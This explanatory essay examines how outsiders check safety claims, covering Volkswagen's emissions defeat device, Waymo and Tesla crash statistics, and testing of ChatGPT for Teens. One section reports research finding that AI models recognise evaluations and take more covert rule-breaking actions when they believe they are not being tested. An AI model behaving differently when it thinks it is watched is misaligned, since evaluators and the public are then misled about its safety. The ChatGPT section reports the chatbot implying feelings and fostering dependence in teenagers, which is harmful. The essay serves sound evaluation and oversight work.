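In the official test, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, in a laboratory. A driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American sequence lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Because every car follows the same sequence, regulators can compare models and repeat a doubtful result. But the sequence is published, so a manufacturer knows in advance exactly what the car will have to do. Regulators also had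 laboratory tests for hard acceleration and for driving with the air conditioning on, but no American rule required anyone to check a passenger car's emissions on the road.

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American emissions limits. They concluded that they could not meet the NOx limit with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, according to court documents summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. They therefore wrote software that recognised the published test sequences from the car's movements and switched the engine to a mode that met the limit. At other times, the engine emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit. American law prohibits such software, known as a "defeat device".

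Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software to recognise tests more reliably, partly from the angle of the steering wheel, so that the cars spent less time in test mode. Volkswagen installed the new software in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it was meant to improve durability and emissions.

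### Three cars on real roads

The study that exposed Volkswagen's cars began as an attempt to show that diesels could be clean. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the European NOx limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use cars sold under the tighter American limits to show European legislators that manufacturers could do better. It awarded about $69,000 to West Virginia University, whose engineers later described the project in a conference talk (Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

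In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) report that they rented two cars, got a third from a private owner, and checked all three for fault codes. In the spring of 2013, they fitted each car with portable instruments to measure its exhaust on the road and drove it on set routes in California, most of them twice. The report calls the cars Vehicles A, B and C, but the later talk identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW.

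The table gives average NOx emissions as multiples of the legal limit, calculated from the study's measurements in grams per kilometre.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory sequence | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Los Angeles highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Downtown Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 15 | 9.4 |
| Downtown San Diego | 34 | 16 | no data |
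| Downtown San Francisco | no data | 19 | 1.2 |

The study's summary gives 15 to 35 times the limit for the Jetta and 5 to 20 times for the Passat. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) repeats these figures. The summary puts the BMW "at or below" the limit except in the hills, but the BMW's averages on the other routes were slightly above it. With one or two runs per route, that excess means little. EPA's figure of up to 40 times the limit also fits the data. In its worst run in San Diego, when its particle filter was burning off soot, the Jetta emitted 1.72 grams per kilometre, just under 40 times the limit.

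Both Volkswagens had comfortably passed the official driving sequence in a laboratory run by California's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Engineers had derived that sequence from essentially the same downtown Los Angeles route used in the road tests, so unusual driving could hardly explain why the Jetta emitted 45 times as much per kilometre there as in the laboratory. Cold engines could hardly explain it either, because the road tests began with the engine warm, while the laboratory test included a cold start, which normally raises emissions.

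The BMW is a useful comparison because it had to meet the same NOx limit. Its test in downtown Los Angeles was easier because the team happened to drive it on a public holiday, when traffic was light. But in San Francisco the BMW stayed close to the limit, while the Passat emitted 19 times the legal amount.

None of this proved that Volkswagen had cheated. Even the BMW emitted more than nine times the limit in the hills, and the Passat sometimes fell below it when cruising on flat highway. Thompson and colleagues suggested ordinary engineering reasons for the Passat's results, such as an undersized catalyst or a setting that saved exhaust-cleaning fluid. They took the laboratory results as further confirmation that the two Volkswagens were "operating as intended", and the cars did indeed have no malfunction. They also warned against generalising from three cars.

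### From the study to the admission

The team presented its data on 30 March 2014 and delivered the final report on 15 May. CARB and EPA then asked Volkswagen to explain the gap between its cars' road and laboratory results. According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen employees followed a strategy of disclosing as little as possible. They gave the regulators test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults, while the regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall.

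On 3 September 2015, 17 months after the first presentation, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a defeat device. According to EPA's notice of violation, they did so only once it was clear that the two agencies would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. The university had exposed the discrepancy but had no power to make Volkswagen explain it, whereas the regulators could keep the company's next models off the market.

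Volkswagen's first admission did not cover all the affected cars. EPA's notice of 18 September 2015 concerned roughly 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A second notice, on 2 November, alleged that some newer 3.0-litre Volkswagens, Audis and Porsches emitted up to nine times the limit. On 19 November Volkswagen told EPA that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device. The two groups make up the total of about 590,000 cars.

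In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. With earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, the total was about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car, more than the cars' average sale price of $28,000. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees. Such penalties ought to keep a company honest, but they came after seven years of sales. Carder and colleagues note that in an earlier case, when the EPA sued Volkswagen over defeat devices on four of its 1973 vehicles, the company settled for only $120,000.

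### Why the cheaper test was better evidence

A dirty car with a defeat device passes the laboratory test just as a clean car does. If every dirty car had one, clean and dirty cars would be about equally likely to pass (a likelihood ratio of about one), and a buyer would learn nothing from a pass, however competent and independent the laboratory was. On the road, the software ran the Volkswagens as it did for their owners, so the emissions depended on whether the car was actually clean. Outsiders therefore learned more from a project that cost about as much as two or three of the cars than they had from years of official certificates.

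Road tests of the same car can give widely different results because traffic, weather and hills vary. The Jetta's NOx emissions on the highway route roughly doubled from one run to the next, when the car met rush-hour traffic and its particle filter was cleaning itself. Such variation would make it hard to set a fair legal limit based on a single drive. Laboratory tests are better for comparing cars under identical conditions, but road tests are better for checking whether the laboratory results hold elsewhere.

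A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, and CARB told manufacturers that it would begin enhanced testing of diesel cars. Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its vehicles with the type of portable instruments that researchers had used to detect its cars' excess emissions. Carder and colleagues also proposed "surprise" driving sequences, or sequences that regulators would change from time to time.

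### When an AI model recognises a test

AI developers base many of their safety claims on tests too. An evaluator (an outside organisation that tests AI systems or reviews a developer's safety work) may put a model in an invented situation where it could deceive its user or break a rule, and record what it does. Evaluation awareness is the model's recognition that it is being tested. The result is misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises the test, but the model might behave the same way in either case.

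OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. This count misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, and some of a measured rise may come from a model putting more of its reasoning into words.

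The two organisations' joint paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), also examined whether this recognition affected the models' behaviour. Researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The models took more covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, when researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they added such remarks. At least in these experiments, some of the good behaviour depended on the model thinking it was being tested.

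The example from the beginning, in which 95 per cent of safe products and 20 per cent of unsafe ones pass a check, can show how much recognition weakens a check. Suppose the check is a single run, and an unsafe model that recognises it behaves as well as a safe one. If unsafe models recognise the check 2 per cent of the time, a pass raises belief in safety from 80 per cent to 94.6 per cent, almost as much as before. If they recognise it 20.6 per cent of the time, belief rises to 91.5 per cent. If they recognise it half the time, belief rises to only 86.9 per cent, which would no longer meet a 90 per cent standard of proof. Real models may do less to exploit a test they recognise, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

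In early 2026 the problem stopped an evaluator from reaching a verdict. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to test before the model's release that February. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, according to the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model. A less scrupulous evaluator could have reported that as a pass. But the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

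Evaluators have begun to look for an equivalent of the road test. In late 2025 OpenAI described a method that takes past conversations with users, strips out identifying details and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Models rarely treated these conversations as tests, presumably because they had been real. Outsiders without access to such records can test a chatbot through ordinary accounts. Neither method easily covers rare and dangerous situations, which seldom come up in everyday use and which nobody would want to create for real.

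In those situations, researchers can try to stop the model from recognising the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it identified patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The increase gives a rough idea of how much ordinary tests understate misbehaviour, though part of it may have come from the suppression disturbing other patterns in the model.

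The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because its engineers wrote software specifically to deceive regulators, whereas an AI model can come to recognise tests, and behave differently in them, through training that nobody designed to produce either result. Its developer may report the test results in good faith and still mislead the public. Investigators then have less to find. Volkswagen could eventually explain its cars because its engineers knew what they had built, but a developer may not know why its model passed. A developer that cites a test as evidence of safety should therefore also publish how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and how it behaved when it did not appear to recognise it.

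## Waymo, Tesla and the claim to drive more safely than people

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and the carmaker Tesla both claim that their technology drives more safely than people do. Self-driving cars are easier to judge than Volkswagen's diesels were, because people notice crashes and the law requires companies to report them, while for years no American regulator measured what the diesels emitted on the road. To check a company's safety claim, an outsider needs to know how many miles the cars drove, what counted as a crash and which human drivers the company used for comparison. Waymo publishes enough for an outsider to check its claim, but Tesla does not.

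Waymo and Tesla mostly sell different things. Waymo's taxis drive around certain cities with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) to ordinary car owners. These systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

### Waymo's figures and its human benchmark

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, compared with average human drivers over the same distance, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

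The human benchmark, which covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Because crashes are more common downtown than in suburbs, Waymo weights the human rate by how much its taxis drive in each part of a city. Human drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report even alleged injuries to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. This correction makes Waymo look better, but without it the company's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

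The published percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, where average drivers would have had 1,024. Because that count is large, chance adds little uncertainty, and the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 per cent. The reduction in serious crashes is larger but less certain, because it is based on only three crashes, against an expected 58. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent.

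Waymo's own researchers developed this method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. Their study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. A later study covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

In a different test, the reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo counted insurance claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Claims are useful evidence because they depend partly on who was to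 blame, and an insurer that underestimates risk loses money. But the Swiss Re study was not independent verification, because four of its six authors also co-wrote Waymo's paper on its first 7.1 million miles.

Waymo's data matter more than its authors' credentials. Anyone can download its mileage by location, the human benchmark for each small area of the map, and a list matching every crash it counted to a report in NHTSA's public database. Outsiders still have to trust that Waymo reported its mileage accurately.

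### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, has reanalysed the crash reports that all self-driving companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed duplicates, read the accounts of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. This addresses the problem that robotaxi companies must report scrapes that human drivers would ignore. Of the 736 genuine crashes, 22 per cent met that test, including borderline cases.

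Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 60 to 75) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes known to have caused an injury, the rate was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89).

The IIHS study has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors had earlier worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist for such research. It also relied on Waymo's mileage data and the companies' own accounts of crashes. But the researchers judged the crashes themselves and built their own benchmark for human drivers, and insurers have little reason to favour a robotaxi company.

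The table compares the two benchmarks city by city, in injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS human rates are raised here by the same correction for unreported crashes that Waymo uses. They cover 2021 to 2024, while Waymo's figures run to June 2026.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, from IIHS | Reduction on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 | 71%, 71% |
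| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 65%, 66% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 84%, 75% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 | 90%, 64% |

Waymo and IIHS estimate almost identical crash rates for human drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as IIHS's, largely because it concentrates on the dense streets where the taxis drive, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer, but even against the broader one its cars have about two-thirds fewer injury crashes.

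Some of Waymo's publicity depends heavily on the benchmark. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between the 1,024 injury crashes expected and the 183 that happened. Using the IIHS rates for the four cities in the table would reduce the difference to about 420. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is strong, but it does not justify saying "at least" 841.

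Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo answers that its cars also set off far fewer airbags, a measure that does not depend on whether the car has passengers. Empty trips add traffic, but with an injury rate 82 per cent lower, the taxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replace before injuries rose.

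The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". A sober, attentive driver might do much better than the average, although nobody has good mileage data for such drivers.

Journalists who looked at individual crashes also reached a favourable view. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious, which can also be dangerous. One car strayed onto a freeway it was not equipped to use and stopped in a lane. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto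 the road below.

Raw crash counts can make the same record look alarming. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 self-driving crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026. That is mostly because Waymo runs most of the cars. In Los Angeles County, its crashes rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but a Los Angeles Times analysis in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crashes per million miles were falling.

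### What Tesla compares

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its software, but its figures are much weaker evidence of safety. In early 2021 Tesla reported one crash for every 4.19 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with a national average of one every 484,000 miles. That made Autopilot seem almost nine times as safe as the average driver. Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 were 6.36 million and 702,000 miles, which give about the same ratio.

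Much of the gap in 2021 came from the definition of a crash. Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but the national figure covered all police-reported crashes. NHTSA noted in 2024 that airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. A national figure limited to those crashes would have been one every 2.7 million miles, and Tesla's advantage would have shrunk from a factor of 8.7 to 1.6. Another mismatch worked against Tesla, because the national total counts a collision between two cars as one crash. The average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, and correcting for that as well raises the factor to about 2.8.

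Drivers use Autopilot mainly on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile. In the areas IIHS studied, 22 per cent of drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. If freeways carried a third of the traffic there, a driver would crash about 44 per cent less often per mile on a freeway than on other roads, even without help from software.

Teslas are also newer than the average American car. Swiss Re's results imply that recent models have about 14 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than cars in general. Tesla's own figures from 2021 show how much of its advantage did not come from Autopilot. Teslas driven with Autopilot off, but with features such as automatic emergency braking on, went 2.05 million miles between crashes. Teslas using Autopilot looked twice as safe as those cars, but the cars with Autopilot off probably spent more of their time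 on city streets.

A person supervises Tesla's software, so the company's figures might show that its customers drive safely with the software on, but they cannot show how safely the car would drive alone. If the car heads towards a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel in time, there is no crash to count. Supervision also has its own dangers. IIHS, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), warns that monotony tires drivers and that many trust such systems too much.

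Tesla replies that it counts any crash within five seconds of Autopilot switching off, so handing control back at the last moment does not hide a failure. It also tells drivers to stay attentive. In November 2025 it began publishing separate figures for FSD, claiming about five million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers. These figures are more informative than the Autopilot ones, but outsiders still lack the mileage by city and road type they would need to repeat the calculation.

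Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, would make a better comparison with Waymo's. But companies other than Waymo publish little or no driverless mileage, according to Teoh and colleagues, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin, though this is not a finding of fault. Asked why the Austin service stopped at 11 p.m., Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was still trying to avoid running over pets in the dark, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). His admission of a specific weakness is believable, but passengers can't learn from it how often the cars crash.

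### Names that make a promise

Names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" are safety claims, because they suggest that the driver can stop paying attention. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with these names. In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain. By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and the DMV dropped the threatened suspension.

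In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 Florida crash that killed a woman and badly injured her companion, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the system's speed control. It said it would appeal. Juries in two California cases had sided with Tesla in 2023. These cases show that some people relied on Autopilot more than its instructions allowed, but a verdict on one crash is little evidence of how often Teslas crash.

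### How many miles prove that a car rarely kills

Deaths are so rare that even an excellent car would need to drive an enormous distance to prove itself. Suppose that a type of car is involved in deaths at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, each independent of the others. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below $\lambda$, it has to drive far enough without a death that a car with that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same:

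$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

In *Driving to Safety*, published by the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Using the American rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before selling to the public.

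Confidence of 95 per cent does not mean that the car is 95 per cent likely to be safer than people. A car that never kills is 20 times as likely to drive 275 million miles without a death as one that kills at the human rate. For a car that kills at half the human rate, this likelihood ratio is only 4.5.

Any deaths along the way make the proof longer:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
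|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles. Before the end of June 2026, one person had died in a San Francisco collision involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo, and a motorcyclist had died in Arizona after hitting a Waymo. The company does not appear to have been at fault in either case. Leaving these deaths out would be unfair, because the human rate includes blameless drivers too. But counting them is somewhat harsh on Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. With two deaths, Waymo would need 578 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the human one. At its recent pace of four million miles a week, that would take about another year and a half, if nobody else died. Waymo says that it does not yet have enough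 miles to judge its effect on deaths.

Injuries are common enough that a claim about them can be tested much sooner than a claim about deaths. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car with no such crashes would need to drive only about 800,000 miles to pass the same test. Waymo's claim about injuries is therefore well established. A claim that it prevents deaths still depends on the reasonable guess that a car which causes far fewer serious injuries will also kill fewer people.

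### Wide use as evidence, and the cost of doubt

Waymo is a strong counterexample to the idea that people should believe safety claims less as a technology spreads. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes of any kind per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 15.5 for Uber drivers. The cars had covered only about a million miles there, so a sceptic could reasonably have seen no clear difference. They have now driven more than 200 times as far, and the same sceptic would have to explain why they have had hundreds fewer injury crashes than would be expected of human drivers. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, which no test programme could have matched before release.

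Wide use provides this evidence only if somebody records both the failures and the amount of use, and for years nobody recorded the failures of Volkswagen's diesels. The evidence also applies only to one company's product, so Waymo's good record would have been a poor reason to trust Cruise, then its main rival. Cruise crashed more often per mile in the early San Francisco comparison. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later found that Cruise had failed to report the crash fully.

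Doubting a true safety claim can also kill people if it delays a safer product. In a 2017 modelling study for RAND, Kalra and Groves compared introducing self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Introducing them early saved more lives in most of the scenarios they considered, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. Human drivers go on killing people during the wait, and the cars may improve faster once they are in use. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presented the study to policymakers as the debate over the first federal rules began.

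Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. Early in 2026 Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. If that is right, shutting the service down for a year would mean about 46 more serious crashes. If it is badly wrong, and the cars have twice as many serious crashes as human drivers, keeping the service running would add about 44. Because the two losses are nearly equal, keeping it running requires only about 50 per cent confidence in Waymo's claim, and the IIHS results justify much more than that. Demanding near-certainty would make sense if the alternative were harmless, but the alternative is ordinary driving, which kills nearly 40,000 Americans a year.

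A bad crash can turn the public against the whole technology, which weakens Kalra and Groves's argument. Uber's self-driving programme never recovered after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A company that releases its cars too early may therefore delay the benefits it promised. The argument also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers on the day of release, when there is least evidence that they are.

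### Who bears the risk while the evidence comes in

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians and cyclists around it never agreed to take part in a test. Matthew Raifman, who studies self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that California is "taking on a lot of that trial and error". If a new car were as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die in the 275 million miles needed to prove its safety. If it were five times as dangerous, about 15 would die unless someone stopped it. A regulator with good data could expect to see three deaths in the first 55 million miles, compared with 0.6 for human drivers, and could step in long before 15 people had died.

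Expanding slowly limits the harm in the same way. Waymo's driverless cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, and 20.9 million in 2024. But a slow start helps outsiders little if the company keeps its mileage secret, and American law still does not require companies to publish it.

Even a long record can go out of date, because the software changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, arguing correctly that recent miles make up a large share and that smaller samples would be less reliable. But if an update doubled the rate of injury crashes over the latest ten million miles, there would be about seven extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. Someone who looked at those miles separately would see about 13 injury crashes where they expected 7, and would have good reason to investigate. Companies that cite a long record should therefore also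 publish separate results for recent versions.

The record also provides little evidence of safety on roads where the cars have hardly driven. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where it began carrying paying passengers in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov promised a "strong focus on system safety and reliability" there. His co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, acknowledged that the unusual situations on freeways were different.

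In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway service because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June to correct the software, and resumed the service in July. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three of its taxis entered another closed construction zone on 5 November. The next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" and noting that the problem had returned after Waymo's earlier corrections.

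Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the latest construction-zone incidents. But that also means such incidents would not have appeared in its crash statistics, however often they happened, and a crew working in a closed lane could have been in serious danger long before the crash rate rose. Smart Cities Dive reports that in July Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, had said that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". That is good advice for city streets, where the data exist. Waymo had no comparable record on freeways, and the DMV knew of a series of similar failures there and a fix that had not worked. It banned Waymo only from freeways, so the cars could still drive on city streets, where they had a long record.

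## OpenAI's promises about ChatGPT for Teens

American law makes robotaxi companies report their crashes, but nobody keeps a public record of conversations in which a chatbot fails to protect a child. Outsiders checking a chatbot company's safety claims therefore have to pose as children and see how the product responds. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, tested ChatGPT this way in the summer of 2026, before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. It found that only some of the promised safeguards worked. OpenAI disputes the results, especially those on alerts to parents.

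### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, said that anyone who gave an age from 13 to 17, or whom the company's software estimated to be under 18, would get the new version automatically. This version is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT applies to teenagers' accounts, not a separate AI model.

OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections", switched on by default. Parents who linked their account to their child's would get alerts "in limited high-risk situations". These alerts already covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI was adding eating disorders. The company also said ChatGPT should not talk romantically to teenagers, make them emotionally dependent on it or "imply that it has feelings or consciousness". For homework, a study mode would offer hints and questions instead of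 answers. Parents could set Study Hours, when this mode would be on by default, and reminders would steer teenagers towards it if they seemed to want a shortcut.

OpenAI qualified most of these promises. It said the protections were "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content and the alerts were for "limited" situations. It gave no figure for how often any safeguard works. OpenAI did not quite say that it would warn parents if their child was suicidal, though a parent who read the announcement quickly might well have concluded that it would.

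### The same prompts before and after launch

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts between 13 July and 17 August. From 25 August to 28 September, it ran the same prompts on accounts in the new teen mode. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each round.

The mental-health part of the test had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific health professional or a general medical service. Testers recorded whether each answer gave one. Four experts, including practising psychiatrists and a paediatrician, judged the quality of the answers.

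Several safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, as it had before the launch, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for extreme dieting. Some of its answers about eating disorders had improved. It would not name a minimum number of calories, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly urged a supposed 13-year-old to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

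The results for crisis referrals were less reassuring:

| Answers to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

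After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's answers that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression and from 88 to 77 per cent for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for drugs. Before the launch, nearly all its answers to the 201 prompts asked at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13 per cent asked any.

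ChatGPT still talked like a friend. The institute tested 168 prompts about relationships and growing up on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers were much the same as before the launch. When a tester said that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," using the same words in both rounds of testing. It told another tester that it liked the way their chats jumped between subjects. That implies ChatGPT has feelings, which OpenAI had said it should not do. Some of the institute's other complaints are harsher, such as its objection to phrases like "I understand", which many people would take as ordinary politeness.

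The study tools were easy to avoid. Teenagers could click "Show me the answer" or, during Study Hours, delete "@study" from the start of a message. With study mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91 per cent of runs, but ChatGPT then completed the assignment in all 80 of them, compared with about 80 per cent before the launch. OpenAI said that the way out of Study Hours was deliberate (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). That is a fair answer, since the company had promised only that study mode would be on by default. It is a weaker defence of the homework reminders, because parents could reasonably have expected them to reduce the number of assignments ChatGPT completes.

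### What a before-and-after design can show

The institute used identical prompts in both rounds, so harder questions cannot explain why ChatGPT gave fewer hotline referrals in the second. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not be the cause. Running the prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped to separate the two explanations. If referrals had also fallen by ten points for adults, the likely cause would have been a change to ChatGPT as a whole.

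OpenAI had promised stronger protections, but after the launch its product named a hotline less often in response to the same prompts. Whether the model or the settings caused this hardly matters to a parent, because the child gets both together.

Some of the differences could be due to chance, since ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time. Treating the two rounds as independent samples of 201 answers each gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percentage points for the fall in hotline referrals. The interval for referrals to a professional is almost the same. The share of answers with any resource fell from 77 to 74 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

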